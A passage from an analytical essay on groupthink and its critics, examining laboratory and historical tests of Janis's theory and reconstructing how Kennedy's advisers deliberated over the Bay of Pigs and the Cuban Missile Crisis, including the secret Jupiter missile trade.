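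Janis thought that people who feel accepted by a group are less afraid of punishment for speaking out, and he did not claim that close groups always decide badly. He argued that cohesion increases sincere agreement, because members who do not want to create disunity come to believe in whatever the leader or the majority proposes. Schlesinger, however, kept quiet without being convinced. Clark McCauley, who re-examined Janis's cases in 1989, concluded that the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions both involved members complying in public without agreeing in private. The difference matters for prevention because a secret ballot would have revealed Schlesinger's opinion but cannot reveal doubts that members have already talked themselves out of.

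### Politics and misunderstanding at the Bay of Pigs

Roderick Kramer, an organisational psychologist at Stanford, re-examined the case 25 years after Janis, using declassified documents, oral histories and memoirs that Janis had lacked. He concluded that Janis had overstated the group's influence. In Kramer's account, Kennedy judged his options mainly by their political consequences, and wanted to avoid a political defeat and damage to his reputation.

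Cancelling the invasion would certainly have done Kennedy some political harm. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that some of the exiles, and probably a few of the officials organising them, would have told the press that he had abandoned a plan to liberate Cuba. He also heard more dissent than the word "groupthink" suggests. Schlesinger and Fulbright told him they were opposed, and Rusk wrote that he had "expressed my opposition privately". These facts favour Kramer's explanation, because Kennedy was not cut off from criticism and went ahead despite hearing at least two and perhaps three objections. Yet the advisers never weighed the objections together. Despite his own doubts, Rusk did not tell the group that three officials who had learned of the plan strongly objected to it: his undersecretary Chester Bowles, his intelligence chief Roger Hilsman, and Edward Murrow, who ran the US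 Information Agency. The two explanations are also quite compatible, since a president who dreads the harm from cancelling has little reason to encourage doubters. If Kramer is right, public opinion affected this secret decision through Kennedy's expectation of how he would look.

*Ships in the Night* (Gleijeses, 1995) draws on new documents and interviews with participants to argue that the CIA and the White House misunderstood each other over the Bay of Pigs. Kennedy's staff assumed that the exiles could take to the mountains as guerrillas if the landing failed, while the CIA's planners assumed that Kennedy would send in American forces rather than let it fail. Secrecy made the mistake easier to miss; Rusk recalled that "very little was put on paper". This resembles Janis's illusion of unanimity, but it can arise between two organisations that are not close.

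Kennedy also looked for an organisational remedy and had Schlesinger study the British secret services. A month after the landing, Schlesinger wrote in a memorandum that the British example was most useful in showing how to keep a clandestine service "under continuous policy control" (National Security Archive, 2026).

### Tests on historical crises

Janis chose his main cases because they were disasters, and added two successes, the Marshall Plan for rebuilding Europe and the Cuban Missile Crisis, for contrast. Cases picked this way can suggest a theory, but they cannot show how often close groups decide well. Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, scored 19 crises that American presidents faced between 1947 and 1973 for the seven defects in deliberation. Outside experts rated how each crisis had turned out for American interests and for international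 conflict. Crises with many defects tended to end worse on both measures.

That result supports only the link between poor deliberation and poor outcomes, and has no bearing on whether cohesion caused the defects in deliberation. The link is also a correlation, and a crisis with no good options may both impair deliberation and end badly.

Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, checked the coding of the Cuban Missile Crisis, the best documented of the 19 cases. He argued that Herek and colleagues had relied on sources that looked incomplete in light of new evidence, and he objected to both their criteria and their conclusions. Their reply, *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis*, appeared in the same issue of the journal. Recoding one crisis would not change a pattern across 19 by much, but if the best documented case was coded wrongly, the others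 may be worse, and the errors may not be random. Participants in a crisis that ended well like to remember their deliberations as careful, and historians who know the ending may believe them. Such errors would make good process appear linked to good outcomes even if it were not.

Schafer and Crichlow (2002), in *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, repeated the exercise with 31 decisions from 1975 to 1993 and had 21 foreign policy experts rate the outcomes. They found that outcomes were related to how the group was structured and how it handled information. Stress and time pressure made very little difference to outcomes or to how well groups handled information, so it is less likely that hard situations explain the whole pattern. This is weak evidence about how a president would decide with ten minutes to answer a missile warning, because there are almost no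 such decisions to study. *Decision-Making in U.S. Foreign Policy Crises* (2022) covers all the American cases in a standard dataset of international crises. After allowing for differences in power, it also links the violence the United States used to advisory structure, together with leaders' traits and the political context.

Tetlock, Peterson and colleagues (1992), in *Assessing political group dynamics*, tested more of the chain at once. They took ten decisions, Janis's seven and three others, and used a Q-sort, in which a coder ranks a fixed set of statements from most to least typical of the group that a historian describes. They then compared each ranking with those that ideal cases of groupthink and careful deliberation would produce. The results matched Janis's classification of all seven of his cases. Of the other three, the British cabinet's appeasement of Nazi Germany fitted groupthink.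 The two American rescue operations did not. These were the 1975 rescue of the crew of the *Mayaguez*, an American ship that Cambodian forces had seized, and the 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. The Iran operation failed and eight American servicemen died, which shows that careful deliberation does not guarantee success.

Tetlock and colleagues also estimated how strongly each stage of the chain predicted the next. Faults in a group's structure and procedures strongly predicted the drive for agreement, which predicted the symptoms, which in turn predicted the defects. Cohesion and a threatening situation were each only weakly linked to the drive for agreement. Ten cases are few for estimating so many links, and the coders relied on historians who knew how each decision had turned out. Even so, the same method that confirmed Janis's choice of cases gave little support to cohesion,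 the cause he considered most important.

Schafer and Crichlow (1996), in *Antecedents of groupthink*, re-examined the 19 crises to find which conditions were associated with the defects. They identified five: no tradition of impartial leadership, no tradition of methodical procedure, overestimation of the group, closed-mindedness, and pressure towards uniformity. The last three are broader names for Janis's symptoms, so the findings on leadership and procedure are more informative. Similarity among members did not correlate with faulty decisions, although McCauley had identified it as one of the best predictors of groupthink in Janis's own cases, along with insulation and a leader who promotes his preference.

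Some of these disagreements arise because the concepts fit the evidence loosely. A 1984 study by Smith, which Esser reviews, found all eight symptoms of groupthink in the decision to attempt the Iranian rescue, but Tetlock and colleagues classed that decision as careful. Bertram Raven studied twelve men around Nixon who were involved in the Watergate cover-up and found no general warmth among them, only loyalty to Nixon and a wish to belong. Janis replied that the real decision group had five members and was cohesive. He may have been right, but a theory becomes hard to refute if its defenders can change who counts as the group after seeing the evidence.

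### Tests in the laboratory

Experimenters can change one antecedent of groupthink while holding the others constant. Esser reviewed eleven such studies. In some, the experimenters created cohesion by putting friends together, by telling strangers that their personalities were compatible, or by having members discuss their similarities and wear group labels. The effects were weak. Brian Mullen and colleagues pooled nine laboratory studies in 1994 and found no overall relationship between cohesion and decision quality.

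In three of the studies, members of cohesive groups censored themselves less than members of loosely knit ones. Esser counts this against the theory. But the theory has a weakness here, because Janis could have claimed the same result as support, having written that accepted members feel freer to speak.

Cohesion did seem to do harm in combination with other conditions. In a 1992 experiment, Marlene Turner and colleagues told some groups that they would be filmed and that trainers would show the tape to classes if they performed badly. Cohesive groups under this threat made poor decisions, but so did loosely knit groups under little threat. In a further experiment, groups under the same threat decided better when they had an excuse ready for a poor performance, which suggests that fear of blame caused some of the harm. In 1984, Esser and a colleague found that highly cohesive groups without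 a proper procedure disagreed least and made the worst decisions. Their planned analysis had shown no such effect, and they found it only after regrouping the participants by how close they said they felt.

Embarrassment in front of a training class is a mild threat compared with nuclear war, and participants who meet for an afternoon have no careers or departments to protect. The laboratory results are therefore more useful for comparing causes than for estimating how large their effects would be in a crisis.

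### Nine advisers

A small calculation shows why agreement can make a group worse. Suppose nine advisers, counting the leader as one of them, must choose between two courses of action. Each has a 60% chance of being right, and they judge independently, so that one adviser's mistake makes another's no more likely. The majority is right if at least five of them are right:

P(majority right) = Σ C(9, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(9−k), summed over k = 5 to 9, ≈ 0.73

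Here C(9, k) is the number of ways to pick *k* advisers out of nine. The group is right 73% of the time, although no member does better than 60%, because scattered mistakes tend to cancel out. If everybody follows the leader, the vote reflects only the leader's judgement, and the figure falls back to 60%. The same happens if only four of the other eight follow, because they and the leader form a majority.

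| Advisers who copy the leader | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| None | 73% |
| One | 71% |
| Two | 67% |
| Three | 62% |
| Four or more | 60% |

Four followers are enough to remove the whole benefit, because they and the leader can outvote the other four, however independently those four think.

By the same calculation, a majority is less reliable than a single adviser when each adviser is more likely to be wrong than right. If each has only a 40% chance of being right, perhaps because they all trusted the same faulty intelligence report, and they vote independently, the majority is right just 27% of the time. Groups therefore need members who are more often right than wrong, as well as members who disagree.

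In 2022, Joshua Kertzer, Marcus Holmes, Brad LeVeck and Carly Wayne published three large group experiments on biases that push individuals towards hawkish choices in foreign policy. People tend to value a proposal less because an adversary made it, to assume that an adversary meant the harm it caused, and to gamble when every option looks like a loss. Groups showed these biases as strongly as individuals did. It made no significant difference whether a leader decided or the members decided as equals, and diverse groups were about as biased as similar ones. The participants weren't deciding on a real war, but the results are still evidence against expecting discussion to correct a hawkish leader's errors. Discussion can fail even when nobody suppresses dissent, because members who begin with the same bias have no objection to raise.

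### Groups too divided to decide

A group can also fail because its members cannot agree. In what Alex Mintz and Carly Wayne call polythink, members hold so many conflicting views that they leak against one another, settle for the least objectionable option, or decide nothing. Truman's three-member committee on the hydrogen bomb quarrelled and had some of these problems, but he could end the deadlock because the decision was his alone.

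Requiring consensus can easily lead to deadlock, as the nine advisers show. If all nine must agree and none will defer, they unanimously choose the right answer about 1% of the time and the wrong one almost never. The rest of the time, they reach no decision. Any group that needs consensus therefore needs some willingness to give way, and what Janis called a drive for agreement is partly just how such groups reach decisions. A majority vote avoids this problem. In a 1993 experiment, Tatsuya Kameda and Shinkichi Sugimori found that groups that had to be unanimous made worse decisions than groups that could decide by majority.

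Janis's remedies against conformity can make division worse. In the experiments on hawkish bias, diverse groups were slightly more likely to end in disagreement but were no less biased. A divided group needs nearly the opposite of Janis's advice, and it is hard for people in a meeting to tell whether their group is too conformist or too divided.

### What the model leaves out

Janis's account of groupthink starts with a group that already exists. In the decisions of 1945 and 1947, much of the important work was choosing who would sit on the committee and who would not know it existed. Janis lists insulation among the antecedents of groupthink, as a condition that encourages conformity. But insulation can also do harm without conformity, as it did when Stimson could not discuss surrender terms and the bomb in front of the same people.

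He also paid little attention to what advisers believed before they arrived. Kertzer (2022) presented a dataset of 2,881 foreign policy deliberations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988, with estimates of how hawkish 1,073 decision-makers were. Kertzer and his colleagues argue that advisers' existing views on the use of force shaped what the United States did, through their part in the deliberations. If so, a president settles some of the outcome when he appoints his advisers, before anyone feels pressure to conform. That would support both sides of the question of whether the group or the political culture decides. Different advisers would have changed some choices, but presidents draw their advisers from a governing class whose members may think alike about force.

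The model does not require the leader to have any special power either. Paul 't Hart studied the Iran–Contra affair, in which members of Ronald Reagan's administration secretly sold weapons to Iran. He argued that a strong tie to the leader was enough for officials to fall into groupthink, even if they did not like one another. They complied in advance with what they thought he wanted. 't Hart's version seems a better guide to nuclear decisions than the original, because advisers to a leader with sole authority have more reason to study his wishes than to stay friends with their colleagues.

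### Janis's remedies

Janis based many of his recommendations on what he admired in the Marshall Plan and missile crisis groups, though Qureshi (2026), in *The Application of the Theory of Groupthink to the Cuban Missile Crisis*, disputes that ExComm deserved the praise. Janis wanted leaders to withhold their preferences at first, ask every member to act as a critic, and accept criticism of their own views. The group should split into subgroups under different chairmen, invite outside experts to challenge it, and appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the majority. Other groups should work on the same question separately. Members should test the group's thinking on trusted colleagues in their own departments and spend a session on the rival's intentions. After a provisional decision, they should air any remaining doubts at a "second-chance" meeting.

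Janis admitted that his remedies had drawbacks. Open criticism takes time that a crisis may not allow, and it can hurt feelings and start power struggles. Outside groups increase the risk of leaks. Hardly any of these remedies could be carried out in the few minutes after a missile warning.

The advice to leaders has the best experimental support. In a 1977 experiment by Matie Flowers, groups with directive leaders proposed fewer solutions and used less of the available information. Carrie Leana found in 1985 that groups whose leaders announced a preference early tended to adopt it, although the members privately agreed with it less. In 1994 Richardson found less self-censorship and less mindguarding under leaders who held back. Gregory Moorhead and John Montanari found the opposite effect on one measure, with groups considering more alternatives when the leader promoted a solution, even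 though he discouraged dissent. A president's advisers will also guess at what he does not tell them. Janis later recommended that leaders stay away from some meetings, which deals with this problem more directly.

The evidence on subgroups is indirect. Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe showed in 1987 that people who work alone and then pool their ideas produce more than the same number of people talking together, largely because only one person in a discussion can speak at a time. More ideas are useful to a group that tends to consider only two options. But the experiments were about brainstorming, so we can learn little from them about choosing among ideas. Subgroups also lose their independence once they meet again and learn what the leader thinks.

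Moorhead and Montanari's study is the only laboratory study in Esser's review to examine insulation. Insulated groups considered fewer alternatives and made worse decisions, as Janis would expect, yet they consulted outside experts more often than other groups did. Consulting experts is evidently not enough to ensure a good decision. Kennedy had experts at every Bay of Pigs meeting, but they were the CIA officials whose plan was under discussion. An expert is more likely to help if he has no stake in the plan and knows enough to judge it. The physicists whom Stimson's committee consulted in 1945 lacked that knowledge.

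Devil's advocates work less well than real dissenters. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues reported in 2001 that someone who sincerely held a minority view led others to think of more and better solutions than someone playing the part did. The group knows that the advocate is acting and can treat the objections as a formality. Sincere dissenters in government can be discounted in a similar way. Johnson's aide Bill Moyers had doubts about Vietnam, and Johnson would greet him with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing." According to the historian James Thomson, such people were tolerated as long as they kept their criticism within the group and did not challenge its basic assumptions.

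Accountability is not on Janis's list, although experimenters have had some success with it. In a 1991 study, Marceline Kroon and colleagues told members of some groups that they would have to answer for the decision, individually or together. Those groups had more trouble agreeing, shared influence more evenly and were less willing to take risks than groups that answered to nobody. A second study the following year found similar results for men but not for women. People who make nuclear decisions in secret face little of this pressure. Attlee's ministers, for example, did not have to tell Parliament about the British bomb for sixteen months.

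## How Kennedy's advisers deliberated in October 1962

Janis thought Kennedy's group handled the Cuban Missile Crisis well because its members had learned from the Bay of Pigs. When he published that view in 1972, he had to rely on what the participants had chosen to reveal. But Kennedy had secretly recorded many of the meetings, so scholars can now compare the group's reputation with what its members said at the time.

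On 14 October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed sites in Cuba where the Soviet Union was secretly installing nuclear missiles. Kennedy learned of them on 16 October and met his advisers in secret for the rest of the week. On 22 October he announced the discovery on television, demanded that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdraw the missiles, and declared a naval "quarantine", a blockade limited to weapons. Khrushchev agreed to withdraw them on 28 October. The advisers had already made their biggest choice before the group's first meeting as ExComm, which Zelikow, May and colleagues date to 23 October.

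### The tapes and the memoirs

The tapes run to 43 hours, according to the journalist Michael Dobbs in *Why We Should Still Study the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2008). Only Kennedy, and possibly his brother Robert, knew about the microphones, so almost everyone else spoke without thinking of historians. Kennedy could speak for the record or leave the machine off, and most of his private talks with his brother went unrecorded. Government censors removed some passages, including the first five minutes of 23 October. The sound is poor, and the editors of a 1997 set of transcripts had to replace it with a more accurate set in 2001.

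The memoirs are much less reliable than the recordings. Sheldon Stern, a historian at the Kennedy Library, was the first person outside ExComm to hear the recordings. In History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis ExComm Meetings*, he checks *Thirteen Days*, Robert Kennedy's posthumous 1969 memoir, against them. Robert Kennedy claimed that Rusk often missed meetings, but Rusk attended 19 of the 20 that President Kennedy recorded. Robert Kennedy also claimed that the group spent more of the first five days on the morality of a surprise attack than on anything else. He did raise that question, but the group spent far less time on it than he claimed.

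Arthur Schlesinger, who used Robert Kennedy's papers, called Robert Kennedy "a dove from the start". His evidence was Kennedy's remark on the first day that bombing the missile sites and airports would kill many people. On the tape, Kennedy was complaining that bombing would be too weak a response, and he wanted an invasion. Later that day he wondered aloud about staging an incident to justify one, and mentioned the *Maine*, the American warship whose sinking in 1898 led to war with Spain.

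Matthew Hayes, who studied more than 3,500 newly declassified documents, argues that Robert Kennedy was only making sure that nobody overlooked an option. Stern listened to the tape again and replied, in History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis and the Trollope Ploy Myth*, that Robert Kennedy was scoffing at anything short of invasion. Stern's reading is more convincing because Robert Kennedy kept returning to invasion. But Stern may go too far in describing him as a hawk from the first day to the last, since Dobbs finds that he moved between camps as he picked up signals from his brother and from Moscow.

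Some mistaken memories served no obvious purpose. Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter, remembered the discussion on the night of 27 October as "rancorous", but Bundy transcribed that day's tapes himself and heard nobody raise his voice in anger.

### From an air strike to a blockade

On 16 October the advisers talked mainly about how much of Cuba to bomb. They could bomb the missile sites alone, bomb airfields and air defences as well, or invade. Kennedy said at the first meeting that they were certainly going to take out the missiles. Yet Bernstein writes in *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later* that Kennedy, McNamara and Bundy agreed the missiles did not realistically increase the military threat to the United States. Kennedy wanted to act because he had said publicly in September that he would not allow such weapons in Cuba. He thought doing nothing after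 Khrushchev had defied him would make later confrontations more dangerous.

McNamara's one condition that day was that any air strike had to come before the missiles were operational, because after that nobody could promise to destroy them all before a surviving crew fired one.

The group had moved towards a blockade by 18 October. An air strike would kill Soviet soldiers at once, and Kennedy feared that Khrushchev would respond by seizing West Berlin, a Western-held enclave inside communist East Germany. A blockade might kill nobody and left stronger measures for later. Late that night Kennedy dictated a note to himself, recording that opinion had switched during the day from a strike to a blockade.

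Two other proposals received less attention. John McCone, the director of the CIA, suggested giving Khrushchev and Castro 24 hours to start dismantling the missiles, followed by a massive surprise strike if they refused. Charles Bohlen, a former ambassador to Moscow, wrote to Kennedy on 18 October recommending private diplomacy first. He argued that the United States would still have all its other options if diplomacy failed. Bernstein found no sign that any member of the group pressed this idea seriously.

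Kennedy met the Joint Chiefs of Staff on the morning of 19 October, before leaving on a campaign trip. They wanted a surprise air attack. Kennedy told them that if he attacked Cuba and the Soviets took Berlin, his only option might be to fire nuclear weapons. Curtis LeMay, the air force chief, answered that a blockade would be almost as bad as "the appeasement at Munich", the 1938 agreement that gave Hitler part of Czechoslovakia. He added that Kennedy was in a pretty bad fix, and Kennedy replied that LeMay was in it with him. After Kennedy left, the tape recorded the chiefs complaining about half measures. The meeting changed nobody's mind. Of the chiefs, only their chairman, Maxwell Taylor, sat on ExComm, so after that morning Kennedy heard their views mostly through him.

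While Kennedy was away, the advisers split into two groups. One wrote the case for a blockade and the other the case for an air strike, and then they criticised each other's papers. Bundy, who had argued on 18 October for taking no action, now wanted an air strike. On 20 October Kennedy returned for a formal meeting of the National Security Council. According to JFK: The Last Speech's *Appendix Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting* (2026), the council spent the first twenty minutes on the photographs. Kennedy then chose the blockade and ordered preparations for an air strike in case it failed.

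### The argument over Turkey

A week later the blockade was in place, but the Soviets were still working on the missile sites. On the evening of 26 October Khrushchev hinted in a long private letter to Kennedy that he would remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. On the morning of 27 October Moscow radio broadcast a new demand that the United States also remove its missiles from Turkey. These were fifteen Jupiters, nuclear missiles that Turkey owned, with warheads in American custody. Rusk later recalled being told that a tourist with a small rifle could put holes in them from a public road.

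Kennedy thought at once that he could not refuse Khrushchev's offer, which he said would "look like a very fair trade" to any rational man. He doubted that the United States could justify bombing Cuba, and perhaps losing Berlin in return, to keep missiles it had tried to withdraw the year before. Bundy agreed that the Jupiters were not worth much, but answered that there were "two different audiences". People around the world might like the trade, but NATO governments would conclude that the United States sold out its allies to protect itself. Bundy called their view irrational but also "a terribly powerful fact".

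The table draws mainly on the transcript in Bundy and Blight's *October 27, 1962* (1987) and on Stern's account in History News Network's *October 27, 1962*.

| Participant | What he favoured on 27 October |
|---|---|
| John Kennedy | Discussing Turkey as soon as work on the Cuban sites stopped, and trading the missiles if he had to |
| Dean Rusk, secretary of state | Treating Turkey as a separate matter for NATO; in the evening, promising to remove the Jupiters if Moscow kept the promise secret |
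| Robert McNamara, secretary of defense | Rejecting the public offer; later, disarming the Jupiters so that the Soviets would have less reason to attack Turkey if the United States attacked Cuba |
| McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser | Answering the private letter of 26 October and refusing a trade |
| Robert Kennedy, attorney general | Settling Cuba first and discussing Turkey afterwards |
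| Llewellyn Thompson, former ambassador to Moscow | Refusing to discuss Turkey, because Khrushchev might settle for a promise not to invade Cuba |
| George Ball, undersecretary of state | In the morning, not raising the matter with Turkey; late in the afternoon, making the trade |
| Paul Nitze, assistant secretary of defense | Discussing only Cuba until the crisis was over |
| Douglas Dillon, secretary of the treasury | Avoiding a trade that might put every American base abroad in question |
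| Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Attacking the site that shot down a U-2 that day; he also passed on the chiefs' advice to bomb Cuba by 29 October and then invade |
| Adlai Stevenson, ambassador to the United Nations, by message from New York | Answering the private letter and leaving Turkey out, although he had earlier suggested a trade |

According to Stern, Kennedy's advisers opposed the trade almost unanimously, which is right for the morning but too strong for the whole day. In the late afternoon, while Kennedy was out of the room, Ball said that the Jupiters were obsolete and that he would trade them, and McCone said much the same. McNamara had also been more flexible on 19 October, when he said more than once that the United States would at least have to give up its missiles in Italy and Turkey, according to minutes quoted in *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile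 Crisis* (Welch and Blight, 1987). Some advisers therefore objected more to trading in public, under a Soviet demand, than to losing the missiles.

That afternoon the group learned that a Soviet missile had shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot. Taylor reminded Kennedy that he had agreed several days earlier to retaliate at once if this happened. Kennedy put off the attack and brought the discussion back to Turkey.

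The advisers proposed answering Khrushchev's two letters by accepting the offer of 26 October and ignoring the demand of 27 October. This became known as the Trollope ploy, after the Victorian novelist Anthony Trollope, whose heroines treated vague gestures as marriage proposals. Robert Kennedy claimed the idea as his own in *Thirteen Days*, but Bundy had suggested it on the morning of the 27th and others had taken it up. John Kennedy doubted that Khrushchev could retreat from a public demand. According to Welch and Blight, he agreed to try the ploy only after Thompson argued that Khrushchev might not insist on Turkey. The JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Eighth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962) records that Kennedy even then added an offer to discuss the public proposals to the draft letter.

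### The secret assurance

Kennedy then called a smaller meeting in the Oval Office. Stern counts seven ExComm members there, all chosen by Kennedy, and says they talked for about twenty minutes. No recording exists because Kennedy either forgot to switch on the machine or chose not to. Rusk suggested telling the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the Jupiters would leave Turkey, on condition that Moscow never revealed it. The others gave in, some reluctantly.

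Robert Kennedy met Dobrynin at 7.45 that evening. He said the United States would publicly promise not to invade Cuba, and told him privately that the Jupiters would be gone within a few months. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that Robert Kennedy also warned of a military coup against the president. *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry*, written at the time, gives a milder account, in which Robert Kennedy mentioned, as if in passing, generals and others who were "itching for a fight", and said that events might get out of control.

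ExComm met again at nine o'clock. Kennedy approved calling up the 24 air reserve squadrons that the invasion plan required, with 14,000 personnel and 300 troop carriers. The Office of the Historian's *NSC Executive Committee record of action, October 27* (1962) shows that he also read out a message from General Lauris Norstad, NATO's military commander, about the difficulty that any trade of Turkish for Cuban missiles would cause the alliance. Little more than an hour earlier, Kennedy had sent his brother to promise the removal of the Turkish missiles, and only some of the men listening knew this.

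Bernstein estimates that only about half of Kennedy's top advisers ever learned of the agreement. Vice President Lyndon Johnson never learned of it. According to Welch and Blight, Taylor and Nitze were never even told that Robert Kennedy had gone to see Dobrynin.

Kennedy apparently prepared another way out. In a letter of February 1987, Rusk wrote that Kennedy had asked him to dictate a statement to Andrew Cordier, a former United Nations official then at Columbia University. In the statement, U Thant, the acting secretary-general, would propose removing the missiles from both Turkey and Cuba. Kennedy could then have accepted a public trade as a request from the United Nations instead of a Soviet demand. Cordier was to give U Thant the statement only after a further signal, which Rusk never sent.

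The story fits what Kennedy said on the tapes, but it depends on Rusk's memory after 25 years. By his account, the only other people who knew were Kennedy and Cordier, and both had died by the time he told it. Even if Rusk remembered correctly, preparing the statement did not commit Kennedy to using it.

### How the trade stayed hidden

Hours after Khrushchev agreed on 28 October to withdraw his missiles, Kennedy telephoned former presidents Herbert Hoover, Truman and Dwight Eisenhower. He told them Khrushchev had dropped the demand about Turkey. Eisenhower asked whether the Soviets had wanted anything else, and Kennedy repeated the story. The next day Dobrynin brought Robert Kennedy a letter from Khrushchev that mentioned the trade. Robert Kennedy handed it back and said such a document could irreparably harm his political career.

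Kennedy concealed that he had followed Stevenson's advice, and Stevenson suffered for it. In December 1962 the *Saturday Evening Post* quoted an unnamed official who mocked Stevenson, saying he had "wanted a Munich" because he would have traded American bases for Cuban ones. Portside describes correspondence between one of the article's writers and his editor that indicates the official was Kennedy.

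The air force began taking down the Jupiters in April 1963. Burr and Nuti report in *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis* that Turkey's defence minister warned that removing them would damage confidence in the United States. Henry Kissinger found that almost everyone in Italy's leadership believed Washington had made a deal with Moscow. NATO survived the suspicion, which suggests that Bundy and others had overestimated the harm a trade would do. This is weak evidence, because a public trade would have embarrassed Turkey more.

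The secret lasted about 25 years. In 1989 Sorensen, who had edited *Thirteen Days*, admitted that he had removed Robert Kennedy's explicit references to the trade. Bernstein wonders whether Johnson would have been more willing to compromise in Vietnam if he had known that Kennedy had compromised over Cuba. Nobody can answer that, but Rusk, McNamara and Bundy, who later advised Johnson on Vietnam, knew about the trade because they had been in the Oval Office when Kennedy settled on the secret assurance.

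Another false story blamed officials for the Jupiters still being in Turkey. Robert Kennedy wrote that the president had ordered the missiles out before the crisis, that the State Department had let the matter drop, and that the president was angry when he found out. Stern found no such order, and one Jupiter site was due to pass to Turkish control the month of the crisis. Rusk said he had told the president about Turkey's objections in 1961, and the president had accepted a delay.

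### Janis's praise and his critics

Janis admired how Kennedy's advisers divided into subgroups, questioned outside experts and sometimes met without him. Welch and Blight checked the transcript of 27 October and agreed with Janis that the group had avoided groupthink. Kennedy and his advisers contradicted each other for hours. His absences seem less like a deliberate technique, though, because Stern found that he missed meetings only during two campaign trips.

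Some members also kept quiet in the way Janis worried about. Dillon, Nitze and Taylor said little on 27 October, although they later recalled favouring force. Johnson spoke up mainly when Kennedy had left the room. The members most likely to have censored themselves were therefore those who wanted to attack, whereas at the Bay of Pigs the opponents of the attack kept quiet.

In *Talk at the Brink* (2012), the sociologist David Gibson examined the recorded conversations almost line by line to find out how the group settled on a blockade when every option had frightening consequences. On 16 October, McNamara had said that any air strike should come before the missiles were operational. A blockade would not remove the missiles already in Cuba, so it gave the Soviets time to finish them. Its worst consequence was that, if it failed, Kennedy would have to bomb missiles that were ready to fire.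 The advisers saw this danger early on, but in Gibson's account they came to support the blockade only as they stopped talking about the danger. Speakers left it out, described it vaguely, or were interrupted before they reached it, and others did not take it up.

The timing supports Gibson's argument. On 19 October the CIA reported that two missile sites were already operational. By McNamara's rule it was becoming too late for an air strike, yet the next day Kennedy chose a blockade with an air strike as the fallback. Gibson's argument does not prove that the blockade was a mistake, because an immediate strike carried the same danger at the operational sites. But the group chose the safer option partly because it neglected that option's main risk, which does not fit the careful appraisal that Janis admired.

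Bernstein's criticism is about what the group took for granted. The most important question was why Khrushchev had sent the missiles, and the advisers discussed it only in scraps. They mostly supposed that he wanted leverage over Berlin. Bernstein names three other motives that they nearly ignored:

- Khrushchev may have wanted to protect Cuba. The United States had backed one invasion, and in Operation Mongoose the CIA was running a campaign of sabotage there. On 16 October the Kennedy brothers asked for more of it.
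- He may have wanted to narrow the gap in long-range missiles. The United States had about 177 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union probably only 20 to 44.
- He may have been answering the Jupiters. On 16 October Kennedy compared the missiles in Cuba to putting American missiles in Turkey, apparently forgetting that the United States had done just that. When someone told him so, he seemed to lose interest in the comparison.

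These omissions narrowed the choices. A private approach might have looked weak if Khrushchev was testing American nerve over Berlin, but if he was afraid for Cuba, a private promise not to invade might have been enough. The United States made that promise publicly twelve days later. But a private approach would also have warned Khrushchev that Washington knew about the missiles, and he could have announced them himself while his crews finished work on them. Bohlen's suggestion deserved a proper discussion, though the advisers might still have rejected it.

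Qureshi goes further and calls the belief in a plot against West Berlin false. Bernstein thinks a Berlin motive is possible but weakly supported. It is therefore safer to say that the group failed to examine the premise than that the premise was wrong. Qureshi also argues that the White House punished Stevenson for disagreeing. The "Munich" story supports this, but it appeared after the crisis, so it could not have silenced anyone in October. Stevenson was still offering advice on 27 October. The smear was more likely to discourage people from recommending compromise later.

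### What Allison adds

Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971) explains the crisis using three models. In the first, a government behaves like one rational person who picks the action that best serves its goals. In the organisational model, a government's actions are mostly the output of large organisations following their routines. In the bureaucratic politics model, decisions result from bargaining among officials who each defend their own department's interests.

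The organisational model is most helpful for explaining the air strike option. Kennedy envisaged a small attack on the missile sites. The air force adapted an existing plan for war with Cuba and proposed hundreds of sorties that would also hit airfields, air defences and other targets. Even then, its commanders would not promise to destroy every missile. Allison writes that civilian officials re-examined the question in the second week and found a limited strike more practical than the air force had said. So however thoroughly Kennedy's advisers debated, they were comparing a blockade with the only strike the air force had prepared.

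On the morning of 27 October, Kennedy said he had asked officials days earlier to consider withdrawing the Jupiter missiles from Turkey. According to the official summary at the JFK Library, Ball replied that the State Department had decided it could not raise the subject with the Turks for fear of a disastrous reaction. So nobody had prepared Turkey for a trade when Kennedy wanted to make one.

The bureaucratic model explains the deliberations less well. Welch and Blight found little sign on 27 October that members spoke for their departments. McNamara disagreed with the military chiefs, while the attorney general and the treasury secretary talked about strategy. Dobbs objects that all three models leave out accidents and people who acted without orders. His objection is fair, but it applies more to events elsewhere than to the debate in the Cabinet Room.

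### Whether the group helped

The group almost certainly improved the choice Kennedy made in the first week. On 16 October he meant to bomb the missiles, and most of the people around him were discussing how. Four days later he chose a blockade. In a television interview that December he said that if he had been forced to act in the first 24 hours, he probably would not have chosen as prudently. Time also helped, and he had it because the discovery of the missiles stayed secret. In this case, the insulation that Janis warned about gave people a chance to change their minds. But the extra days would not have helped Kennedy if his advisers had simply agreed with him.

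On 27 October Kennedy reached the better decision largely despite the group. ExComm would have voted heavily against trading the missiles in Turkey for those in Cuba if it had held a vote that morning. His advisers' fears about NATO were reasonable, but few of them weighed those fears as plainly as he did against the alternative, which was probably an attack on Cuba within days. He got his way by moving the decision to a smaller group. This was effective, but Taylor, Nitze and Johnson did not know about the promise he made and so could not point out any flaws in it.

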